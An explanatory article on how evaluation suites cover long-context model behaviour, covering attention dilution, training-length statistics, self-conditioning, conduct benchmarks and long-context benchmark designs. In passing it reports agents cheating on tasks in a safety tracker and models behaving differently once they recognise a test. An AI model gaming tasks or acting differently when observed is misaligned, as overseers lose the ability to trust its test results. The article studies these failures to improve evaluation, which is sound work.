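# How evaluation suites cover long-context model behaviour, and what short tests can certify

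## What counts as a short test, a long input and model behaviour?

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers, academic groups and government institutes test these models with behavioural evaluations, which give a model prompts and judge its outputs rather than its internal workings. An evaluation suite is a set of such tests run together to support a claim about a model. A typical test item is a question, request or small puzzle that fits on a page or two, but people also use the models to read whole code bases, hold conversations that go on for weeks and carry out tasks of several hundred steps. How far results on short items apply to these longer uses depends on what changes in a model as its input grows, and on the claim being made.

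### Tokens, context and attention

Models read text in tokens, and 1,000 tokens make about 750 English words. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next token, including the developer's instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation, results from tools, and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the largest context a model accepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and, at the extreme, 10 million. A window of 1 million tokens can hold an entire Tolstoy-length novel (560,000 words by the survey's count). The models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have windows of this size, and anyone can download their weights.

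A short test is an item with a total context of at most a few thousand tokens. A long input has tens of thousands of tokens or more. These cutoffs are conventions, and for lengths near them, only the exact token count is informative.

Almost all of these models are transformers, a network design built around an operation called attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. At each new position the model computes a vector, the query. Every earlier token has two vectors of its own, a key and a value. The model compares the query with each key (a dot product, scaled by the square root of the vectors' length) and gets a score per token. It then converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

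weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The output is the average of the value vectors under these weights, which are positive and add up to one. A model does this in many parallel "heads" in every layer, so no single set of weights determines the model's output, but the weights in each ordinary softmax head still add up to one.

### What makes a context long

A context can grow because someone adds a long document, because a conversation continues, or because the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps, tool calls and results in one run. The three kinds of long context differ in who wrote the text. A document such as a contract or a code base comes from outside the conversation. A long conversation is partly the model's own earlier answers, and a trajectory can consist almost entirely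 of model output and tool results, with one short request from a person at the start.

Researchers who study "long context" often vary several things together. Length is the number of tokens, position is where the task or the needed information appears in the context, and content is what all the other tokens are about. The number of turns is separate from length. In a task from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), the same number of steps can be spread over many turns, with one step each, or put in a single turn, and models differ in how well they handle the two arrangements. Task duration is also separate. The research organisation METR measures a "time horizon", which *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes is a measure of whole tasks in human working time. A hard proof that takes a mathematician a week may fit in 2,000 tokens,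 while looking up one date in a 200-page contract takes a few minutes but fills a context of more than 100,000 tokens.

Content is the hardest of these to separate from length, since every added token is also added text. Experimenters usually pad a fixed task with text that should not matter, but whether it does depends on the text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, held the length and the position of a fact constant and surrounded the fact with either neutral filler or sentences in the same format. On most of the small open models tested, neutral filler barely reduced accuracy in this retrieval task, while sentences that gave a rival value for the same item eliminated most of it.

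Du and colleagues had earlier tried to test the effect of length alone by hiding the filler from the model's attention while still counting it in the position numbers. Performance still fell, and they concluded that length alone hurts. Liu reproduced the drop but disputes that conclusion, because hidden filler leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never meet in training. In his retrieval task, the same filler did far less harm when the model could see it. His trials cover one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and he doesn't rule out that length by itself harms reasoning. Padding with blank space did hurt one of his models on exam questions.

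### Dilution: more tokens share the same attention

Attention weights add up to one, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes this total as a budget that more positions have to share as the context grows.

If one relevant token has a score of 8 and n other tokens each have a score of 0, the relevant token gets the weight e^8/(e^8 + n), since e^0 is 1. The value of e^8 is about 2,981.

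| Other tokens (n) | Weight on the relevant token at score 8 | Score that would give it a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 14.9 |

The relevant token is identical in every row. To keep its weight, its score must rise by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) for every tenfold increase in length.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove the general version, which they call score dilution. If at least m other tokens score within a distance Δ of the relevant token, its weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). In the example above, Δ is 8 and m is n. If a fixed proportion of the context stays within a fixed distance of the relevant token's score, that token's weight goes to zero as the context grows. To guarantee against the worst case, its lead in score must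 therefore grow with the logarithm of the context length. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) finds the same logarithmic growth, and adds that the scores of irrelevant tokens vary, so the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one scores high by chance.

The equal scores in the example are a simplification that matters. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a study of distracting passages, measured the scores that a model gives to different kinds of text. It estimated that, in a context of 128,000 tokens, one token of a passage that resembles the target adds as much to the softmax denominator as about 340 tokens of unrelated text. On those figures, 300 tokens of such a passage dilute attention about as much as 100,000 tokens of unrelated text. This fits what Liu saw with rival statements, and it means that token count alone is a poor guide to how diluted attention is.

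In Liu's trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed near zero until the attention weight on the needed fact had fallen to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. He measured the weights but did not change them, so this is a correlation. If it holds more widely, a model could look equally good at 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and then fail at 50,000 without warning.

Trained models can partly compensate, because the scores are learned and training on long contexts can teach a model to give relevant tokens a larger lead. Designers also change the attention operation. One method that *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplies every score by a constant times the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the toy example, with a relevant score z and a constant s, the weight becomes n^(sz)/(n^(sz) + n), which rises with length if sz is greater than 1. Another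 approach reduces the number of competitors. *DeepSeek-V4* describes layers that compress groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries. A separate scoring step selects a limited number of these entries, and attention uses them along with a small window of recent tokens. The sum in the denominator then stops growing with the context. However, the model has to select the right entries, because an entry it misses gets no weight in that layer.

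### Distance: long gaps are rare in training

A transformer also needs information about the relative positions of tokens, which most current models encode as the distance between two tokens. They learn to handle a given distance from training sequences that contain it. A training sequence of L tokens contains L − 1 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the maximum distance, L − 1. So even if every sequence fills the training window, only a quarter of all pairs are more than half the window apart, and about 6 per cent are more than three quarters of it apart.

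Real text makes this worse, because many documents are much shorter than the window. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted the distances between tokens in SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus, cut to a window of 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20 per cent of the total, and those of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 per cent. They then trained two small models from scratch with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The length at which each model could still find facts depended much more on how often it had seen the corresponding distances in training than on its nominal window.

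These windows are small by present standards, but the imbalance persists at a larger scale. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, reports that most pre-training still uses a window of 8,192 tokens, and that the median document is 244 tokens long in one web corpus and 77,297 in a corpus of books. Books have also become scarcer in open training data, falling by his figures from roughly 15 per cent of The Pile in 2020 to 0.2 per cent of Dolma in 2024.

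Developers extend a model's context window late in training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a separate stage that extends the window from 4,000 or 8,000 tokens to as many as 256,000, usually in two steps, using 20 billion to 800 billion tokens of text. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gets its million-token window in the last 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion training tokens. For the smaller of the two models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the stage that extends the window from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens uses 50 billion tokens, about 17 billion of them from long documents. The rest is shorter text, which the developers include so that the model does not get worse at short tasks.

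The kind of long text a model is trained on also matters. The long documents for Olmo 3 are scientific PDFs, some with artificial exercises inserted, and none is a long conversation or an agent run. The Solar developers did include agent data in their final training stage. Liu and colleagues found in early 2025 that the common methods of learning from human preferences, which shape how a model treats its users, concentrated on short contexts, and that work on long ones was only beginning. Some developers have since extended this stage of training to long contexts, and *DeepSeek-V4* includes a section on reinforcement learning at a million tokens. But if a model learned to refuse from short examples, its refusals in a long context depend on that training generalising.

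### Conditioning: the model continues what it has read

Dilution and distance would have an effect even if the added text were meaningless. Usually the text has meaning, and the model's output depends on it. Users rely on this when they put three worked examples into a prompt so that the model will follow their pattern. The model also tends to follow patterns nobody intended, including those in its own earlier output.

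Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and in every turn named one word whose number the model had to add to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that the model's earlier answers were either all correct or wrong in a chosen proportion, and compared accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy still declined somewhat with a fully correct history, which they attributed to length, but this decline largely disappeared in very large models. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of wrong answers. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too.

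In this experiment, models that write out their reasoning before answering showed almost none of the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It is not clear why. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than continue the pattern, as an ordinary model would. It may also help that the earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Adding numbers is a narrow task, but the researchers report the same failure in more realistic agent tests.

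A short test with a single prompt cannot show self-conditioning, because the prompt contains none of the model's own earlier output. Padding the prompt with 50,000 tokens of encyclopedia text does not change that, but a hundred very short turns may produce the effect while the context is still quite small.

### Ability and conduct

"Behaviour" covers both ability and conduct, which tests often fail to separate. Ability, which the literature mostly calls capability, is what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Conduct, mostly called propensity, is what the model does with its abilities, such as whether it refuses a harmful request, obeys its instructions, or stays honest when a lie would be easier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)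 credits Shevlane and colleagues (2023) with distinguishing tests for dangerous capabilities from tests for the tendency to use them, and points out that a system's success at a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it.

Failures of ability and failures of conduct are easy to confuse in a long context. Suppose a developer's instruction at the start forbids the model to reveal a customer's address, and 80,000 tokens later the model reveals it. Perhaps dilution left the instruction with almost no weight, which is a failure of ability. Or perhaps the instruction still had its full effect on the model's processing and a later request overrode it, which is a failure of conduct. The output is the same in both cases. A model can also appear well behaved when it fails to help with a harmful request only because it has lost track of the details. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly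 criticises existing tests of propensity for mixing it with capability whenever the test situations vary in difficulty. Differences in length are one source of that variation.

Task performance and refusal behaviour need to be measured separately at each length, because there is no reason to expect them to change together. A model may find every fact in a long file and still become more compliant, or keep refusing correctly while its answers get worse.

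### Three kinds of claim, and what it means to certify

"This failure exists", "it occurs at this rate" and "it never occurs" are different claims, and the same test result supports them unequally.

One verified example shows that a failure occurs at the input length where someone found it. A rate applies only to the population of inputs over which it is measured. The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, may be 98 per cent for short prompts and different for requests that arrive at the end of a long agent run. A claim that something never happens covers every input in its scope, most of which nobody will test. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a safety trial without accidents supports a claim about the tested conditions but cannot establish zero risk.

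In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) examine what happens to such claims when a model behaves differently in tests and in use. They focus on models that recognise a test, but note that the reasoning does not depend on the cause of the difference, so it also applies to length. A claim that a failure exists under the tested conditions still holds. A claim about its rate becomes weaker, because the rate in use may differ. A claim that the rate stays below some limit can be false. For example, if a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tests and the rate in use is 20 points higher, the rate in use is 25 per cent, so a claimed limit of 10 per cent is wrong even though the test seemed to confirm it. They also prove that an average over both conditions cannot reveal the difference between them. Two models may each average 50 per cent, one by scoring 50 in both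 conditions and the other by scoring 100 in one and 0 in the other. A suite that publishes a single score for short and long items combined hides differences between them in the same way.

To certify is to support a claim about untested inputs, with a stated error and stated assumptions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for applying test results to use: the sample has to be large enough, the test inputs have to represent the inputs in use, and success has to generalise beyond the particular items. Adding short prompts increases the sample size, and one can calculate how many are needed, but it doesn't make the sample representative in length. A developer who certifies long-context behaviour from short tests therefore has to assume that dilution, unfamiliar distances and the added text change the behaviour by no more than a stated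 amount. That assumption may be true of a given model, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly says that gaps in testing, in general, create uncertainty and do not prove that a hidden danger exists. But the developer needs evidence for the assumption from a source other than the short tests.

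## How long are the inputs in current evaluation suites?

Existing tests with long inputs could supply some of that evidence, but most of them measure ability. Tests of conduct usually consist of one prompt or a conversation of a few turns.

### Tests of conduct

Many comparisons of model safety draw on a small set of benchmarks. Developers each reported a different selection in 2024, so *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five into a standard suite. Two of these are HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and XSTest, which tests whether it also refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In HELM's versions of both, the input is little more than the question itself. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends each of 400 harmful requests straight to the model, while the original benchmark wraps them in 16 methods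 of attack. The lab's *XSTest* page lists 450 prompts, which HELM runs without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a context).

A well-known XSTest prompt, about how to kill a Python process, is fewer than ten tokens long. Even at 20 tokens each, all 450 prompts would total 9,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of a million-token window. The industry consortium MLCommons also uses artificial single prompts in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, and lists the lack of sustained interactions among the benchmark's limitations.

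Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a newer suite with much the same format, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. The index combines the company's own adversarial test with four public evaluations: FORTRESS, OR-Bench, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety.

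*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 adversarial prompts written by experts on national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own grading questions. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts, many of them harmless but sensitive, and each record on the AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page pairs one prompt with one free-text response. CyberSecEval is a family of security tests from Meta that ranges from single prompts to simulated attacks, so readers can't tell how long the inputs are from the name alone.

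Iris Safety appears to be a version of the Iris Safety Evaluations from Reflection, an AI company and partner of the index. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) use these evaluations to compare safety classifiers. The evaluations consist of English conversations without tool calls or multi-step agent actions. Each category of harm has 60 single-turn conversations and 40 multi-turn ones that average three turns (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), so the overall average is 1.8 turns per conversation.

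By contrast, Beam's developers trained it on tool-use tasks that offered 62 tools on average, and they kept example runs of up to 64,000 tokens. In its web search tasks, a single call to the browsing tool could return 8,000 tokens. These are training conditions rather than records of customer use, but they indicate what the developers expect the model to handle.

Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and leaves malicious tool calls, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to later versions. Other benchmarks cover honesty and sycophancy. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) note that most earlier alignment benchmarks use single-turn interactions, and that many use multiple-choice questions, which test what a model knows about safety more than how it behaves. Their benchmark has 904 scenarios, with conflicting instructions, simulated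 tools and users who apply pressure over several turns. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience in a start-up accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism.

In many of these scenarios, a later turn runs only if the model has already shown some weakness. This saves money, but a model that resists at once is never tested on the rest of the conversation, so its good score is mostly evidence about the opening turns. A model that would resist at turn two but give in at turn twenty could score the same as one that never gives in.

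Some suites, such as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, include multi-turn attacks as well as single prompts. The tracker, a security company's public record of safety tests, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated 8 per cent of the time. But the tracker's headline figure for chemical misuse combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so readers cannot tell from it whether a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

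### Lengths in real use

Many real conversations are as short as the tests. In WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues released in 2024, conversations average about two and a half exchanges. At roughly 300 tokens per user message and 440 per reply, the average conversation is a little under 2,000 tokens. The data come from users of a free public chatbot in 2023 and 2024, so they under-represent programmers and companies.

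Prompts in business and programming traffic are longer. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed requests to OpenRouter, a service that routes them to many models. The average prompt had grown about fourfold since early 2024, from roughly 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and programming requests often exceeded 20,000. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers, so this sample is biased in the opposite direction, towards longer prompts. Both datasets also predate the agents of late 2026, and the present figures for agent work are probably higher.

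Average input lengths also hide the difference between counting requests and counting tokens. Suppose nine requests in ten have 1,000 tokens and the tenth has 100,000. The short requests then contain only 8 per cent of the tokens that the model reads, so a suite of short prompts would represent most requests well but most of the tokens very badly. Which matters more depends on where the harm would occur. A person seeking dangerous instructions may need only one short exchange, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong files will usually do so in the middle of a long task.

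### Long inputs appear mainly in tests of ability

Few of the many long-context benchmarks combine a wide range of tasks with long inputs. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes existing ones as "either broad but short, or long but narrow". Broad suites, such as LongBench and HELMET, mostly use moderate lengths or stop at 128,000 tokens. Suites with longer inputs, such as ∞Bench, LOFT and LongCodeBench, do not show how a broad set of abilities changes with length.

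ATLAS has 6,438 test items in eight areas and tests seven of those areas at set lengths up to 1 million tokens. For most areas, the shortest length is 8,000 tokens, which is already longer than most conduct tests. However, all eight areas cover abilities rather than conduct: retrieval, aggregation, reasoning, question answering, learning from examples, code, memory and a mixed category of realistic tasks.

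Long-context benchmarks also differ in how much they control. Separating the effects of length, position and content requires a test that varies each one while holding the others constant. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, audited 11 popular benchmarks and found none that does this for reasoning tasks. They sorted the benchmarks by how they treat position:

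| Treatment of position | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Varied systematically | Needle in a Haystack, RULER |
| Varied in part, or only for some tasks | BABILong, LongReason, ∞Bench |
| Not controlled | LongBench, SCROLLS, ZeroSCROLLS, L-Eval, LooGLE, 100-LongBench |

The two benchmarks in the first row mainly test whether a model can find or track facts in artificial text. Most of those in the last row use natural documents, where the relevant passage is wherever the author put it. That makes them more realistic, but their average scores can hide a weakness at one position in the input. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that such weaknesses can be severe.

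On 10 May 2026 they also searched the official reports, model cards and announcements of four leading long-context models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) for results on seven families of long-context benchmarks. Of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark family, none appeared in a main table of results, four appeared in less prominent places, and 24 were absent. DeepSeek gave one of the four, a LongBench-V2 score for its base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. The developers of GLM-5.1 gave the other three, for a much smaller stand-in model used to test design choices. For seven benchmarks of agent work and coding, by contrast, 20 of the 28 combinations appeared in main tables.

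These developers may test long inputs in ways the count misses. It covers four Chinese developers and only seven named families, so a developer that published a different test, such as the MRCR retrieval test that ATLAS uses, would still score zero. Agent and coding tasks can also produce long contexts, but a coding benchmark score averages over runs of whatever length the tasks required, so it doesn't show how performance changes with length. Public rankings have also moved away from dedicated long-context tests. Artificial Analysis now lists its own, AA-LCR, among its legacy evaluations, and its current Intelligence Index uses nine other tests, several of them agent tasks.

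### What a test of single responses leaves open

The shortage of long conduct tests would matter less if results on single responses applied to deployed systems anyway. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that in general they do not. They write deployed behaviour as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

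M is the model's weights. S is the scaffolding around the model, including the prompt, memory, retrieved documents, tools and user interface. C is the setting, meaning the users, the kind of task and the human oversight. A benchmark that sends fixed prompts to a model holds S constant and leaves out most of C.

Their example is a medical assistant that two hospitals deploy with identical weights. One hospital passes a question about a drug interaction directly to the model. The other requires the model to ask first about the patient's history, medication and allergies. The two systems behave differently, but no test of M alone can tell them apart because M is the same in both. The same argument applies to length, because documents, memory and tool results all enter the model through its context. A short test fixes S at a nearly empty context, so its result alone cannot determine B when the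 context is nearly full.

The researchers had two trained coders score how far 16 benchmarks measure eight aspects of interaction, such as whether the model clarifies vague requests and whether it retains what a user has told it. None of the 16 tests whether a model helps its user check an answer. In the main group of 11, only one gives even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model reaches an answer. Four benchmarks focus on interaction, but they cover largely different aspects of it.

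Length is not one of the audit's eight aspects, so the audit can make coverage of long conversations look better than it is. For example, it gives MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational quality, the top mark for retention over several turns, although each MT-Bench conversation has only two turns.

The formula proves less than the title suggests. It shows that two systems with the same model can behave differently, but not that they usually do, or by how much. Testing at one value of S would be enough if other evidence showed that refusals hardly change with S, but the paper's second study makes that harder to assume. The researchers gave three leading models the same four scaffolds and compared 180 transcripts. One scaffold, a prompt that told the model to help users verify its answers, raised one model to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another. A developer therefore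 cannot measure a scaffold's effect on one model and apply the same correction to every other model. Direct tests are needed to find out whether the same holds for long contexts.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want to keep tests of single responses, which they consider useful for what they measure. They propose that developers publish a profile instead of a single score, stating the level at which they gathered each piece of evidence.

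### The case for short tests

Short tests take far less compute. A benchmark of 400 prompts with 50 tokens each has 20,000 tokens of input. Placing each prompt at the end of a 100,000-token context raises that to about 40 million, or about 2,000 times as much. A developer can avoid some of this computation by processing the added text once and reusing the result, but only if every prompt follows the same text, which removes the variety a long test needs.

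Short tests are also easier to control, because a bare prompt has no surrounding text or position to vary. Zhang and colleagues studied three lengths, three kinds of surrounding text and two positions, which required 18 combinations for each model. They ran 50 questions per combination, so each result has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

Short tests are also easier to grade. A fixed list of refusal phrases is enough to sort the responses for the OR-Bench results on the AIMS Lab's page. Long outputs are harder to grade, and Huang and colleagues left open-ended summaries out of ATLAS because they found no reliable way to score them. Petrova and Burden used a language model to grade their multi-turn scenarios, and its scores agreed well with human raters' scores (a correlation of 0.84). But the model and the humans rarely agreed on which specific faults had occurred, with an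 overlap of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A total score may therefore be sound even when the explanation for it is not, which is a serious drawback for a developer who wants to know what went wrong in a long conversation.

Even short benchmarks may have more items than they need. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and applied a method from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty and how well it separates better models from worse ones. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent.

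Ten such items represent the benchmark they come from, so if that benchmark has no long inputs, neither do they. The savings are also small compared with the input that long tests need. Cutting the 400-prompt benchmark above to ten prompts saves 19,500 input tokens, less than a fifth of what a single 100,000-token test uses.

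## How is ability on long inputs tested directly?

A direct test puts a question with a known answer into a long text and repeats this at several lengths. It is hard to keep the task the same as the text grows. If the longer version also contains more facts that could be mistaken for the answer, needs more steps or uses a different document, a lower score may have little to do with length. Researchers have tried several designs, but each leaves some factor uncontrolled.

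### Planted facts

In Needle in a Haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, the tester inserts one sentence (the needle) into a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The tester then repeats the test with the needle in other positions and with longer and shorter haystacks. The question and the needle stay the same, so differences in accuracy must come from the length, the position or the surrounding text.

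The needle-in-a-haystack test measures a narrow ability, because the question usually shares words with the needle and the model can find the needle by matching them. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, describes an experiment on this with 18 models. The researchers wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some only loosely related, and placed them at 11 positions in texts of eight lengths. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely related needles. As the texts grew longer, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. Position made no notable difference, although Nelson Liu and colleagues had found in 2023 that models use facts in the middle of a context less well than facts at either end.

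The researchers also added near misses. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a near miss gave a college professor's advice instead. One near miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. The models date from mid-2025, so the size of these drops is out of date, but a perfect score on the plain version still shows only that a model can find an easy match.

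NoLiMa, another variant, removes the words shared by the question and the needle. In one item, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A wrong answer may mean that the model missed the sentence, or that it hasn't learned that the museum is in Helsinki. By Chroma's count, 72.4 per cent of NoLiMa's pairs need outside knowledge of this kind. Asking the same question in a short text helps to separate these causes, since a model that answers correctly there has the outside knowledge.

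RULER, from 2024, added harder synthetic tasks at adjustable lengths, such as finding several needles, following a chain of variables and counting frequent words. Huang and colleagues later left RULER's aggregation tasks out of ATLAS because frontier models had saturated them.

### Repeated requests and graphs

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the input is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. The model has to reproduce a particular answer, for example its third. OpenAI's version has two, four or eight such requests. Matching words is no longer enough, because the wrong answers resemble the right one and only their order distinguishes them. This is close to the competition between similar statements that caused most of the performance loss in Liu's retrieval trials. But MRCR combines several skills, and a model can fail by not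 finding the passage, miscounting or copying badly.

GraphWalks uses almost no natural language. The input is a list of one-way links between nodes with meaningless names, so prior knowledge doesn't help. In one version, the model lists every node that links to a given node (its "parents"). In the other, it performs a breadth-first search, following the links outwards from a starting node, step by step, to a stated depth. The score, F1, combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed. Testers make the input longer by enlarging the graph, but Chroma points out that this also makes the task harder. A drop in scores on longer inputs therefore can't be attributed to length alone.

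### Questions that need the whole input

A model can solve a retrieval task using only a small part of its input. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) contains questions that often depend on most of the input. The context is filled with short texts from existing classification datasets, such as phone messages that are either spam or not, each with an added date and user number. The model may have to work out which label is most common, or how the mix of labels changed after a certain date. It doesn't see the labels, so it has to classify the messages and count the results.

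Each classification is meant to be easy, so the researchers dropped examples that two weaker models both got wrong. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 86 per cent at 8,000 tokens and 46 per cent at 128,000, where no model reached 50 per cent. Accumulated labelling errors explain little of this decline. When the researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano the labels in a separate trial, scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, with no consistently larger gain on longer inputs.

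Part of the decline may come from the scoring, which penalises absolute error rather than relative error. For numerical answers, the score is 0.75 raised to the power of the error. At an average of 57 tokens each, about 130 phone messages fit into 8,000 tokens and about 2,100 into 128,000. A model whose count is wrong by 1 per cent of the messages at both lengths would be off by about 1 in the short input, which scores 0.75, and by 21 in the long one, which scores 0.002.

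Some models' scores also partly reflect a limit on output length, because the models label the examples one by one in their reasoning and run out of room for the answer. Bertsch and colleagues found no answer in 60 per cent of a sample of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces, and responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro that ran over the limit automatically scored zero.

The second part of the benchmark uses real text, taken from transcripts of a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons for hours at a time. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and fans of the show had already recorded the correct answers. The inputs run from 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. The researchers can't change one feature of a transcript and hold the rest constant, as they can with the artificial part.

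### Constructed biographies and natural documents

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tried to build a controlled test from more natural text. They argue that a planted sentence often doesn't fit the text around it, which makes it easier to spot, and that models retrieve numbers more easily than other facts. In their benchmark, LongBioBench, the haystack is a set of invented biographies and the needle is one more biography. A program generates all the biographies, so no model can have memorised the answers.

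The tasks then add one demand at a time. The model first looks up one fact about one person, then several facts about several people, and then has to rank people by age, calculate an age difference or find two people with a given age difference. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on almost all tasks at 2,000 tokens, so later failures are easier to attribute to the longer context. On tests of up to 128,000 tokens, three models averaged over 85 per cent on looking up facts, but the best average for reasoning was 66.5 per cent. This comparison does not fully separate reasoning from retrieval. Because ages are numbers, some models did better at calculating an age difference than at retrieving several facts, even though the calculation also requires retrieval.

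One of the tasks comes close to testing conduct. The researchers delete the needed fact from some contexts, and the model has to answer when the fact is present and decline when it is missing, so it can't do well by always declining. Scores on this task and a citation task were similar across models at 2,000 tokens and showed no clear relation to scores for retrieval and reasoning.

In LongBioBench's basic design, every added biography is also a distractor in the same format, so the input's length and the number of distractors grow together. The generator can also vary the density of distractors, and Yang and colleagues found that density limits performance too. As evidence that the artificial task is realistic, they report that its scores have a correlation of 0.85 with scores on HELMET, a suite with more realistic tasks, while RULER's scores have a correlation of 0.56 with HELMET's. The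 0.85 figure is based on only 12 models, which are now old.

Tests built from natural documents avoid doubts about realism, but their designers give up most of their control over the test. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 test items in English and Chinese, with 250 at each of six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The documents include news, laws, code and dialogues. Some questions depend on one passage, while others require evidence from across the document. The leading models compared in the paper scored 7 to 11 points lower on the second kind.

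Most models also declined with length, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that connecting distant information, rather than reading 256,000 tokens, is now the bottleneck for the best models. They may be right, but the documents differ at each length, and the way questions were selected could have made the decline look smaller. Five models drafted the questions, and the annotators looked for ones that at least one of the five answered wrongly. This removes questions that all five find easy, and there were probably more of those at 8,000 tokens. The five models were also tested, and they took five of the top six places.

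### How ATLAS turns a curve into one number

ATLAS takes several of these tests, including MRCR, GraphWalks and the artificial part of OOLONG, and runs them at eight lengths that double from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. For each ability this gives a curve of scores. Huang and colleagues reduce the curve to the area under it, divided by the range of lengths:

score = sum of (tokens between two neighbouring lengths × average of their two scores) / (longest length − shortest length)

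Take two imaginary models. Model A is excellent up to 128,000 tokens and then declines, while Model B is mediocre at every length. (The lengths are in units of 1,024 tokens, so 1 million is 1,024K.)

| Length | Weight in the final score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K, 16K, 32K, 64K and 128K together | 18% | 95 at each | 70 at each |
| 256K | 19% | 80 | 70 |
| 512K | 38% | 50 | 70 |
| 1,024K | 25% | 20 | 70 |

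For Model A, the sum is 120 × 95 + 128 × 87.5 + 256 × 65 + 512 × 35 = 57,160. Dividing by 1,016 gives 56.3, which is lower than Model B's 70. Model A would win on an ordinary average of its eight scores, which is 78. If the range stops at 128K, Model A wins by 95 to 70.

Each test length is double the one before, so half of the token range lies between 512K and 1,024K, and the weights reflect this. The two longest lengths make up 63 per cent of the final score, and the 8K test makes up less than half a per cent. This weighting suits a buyer who needs a model for million-token inputs, but the curve is more useful to somebody who mostly sends 20,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues tried other weights, which changed the scores but hardly changed the ranking of models.

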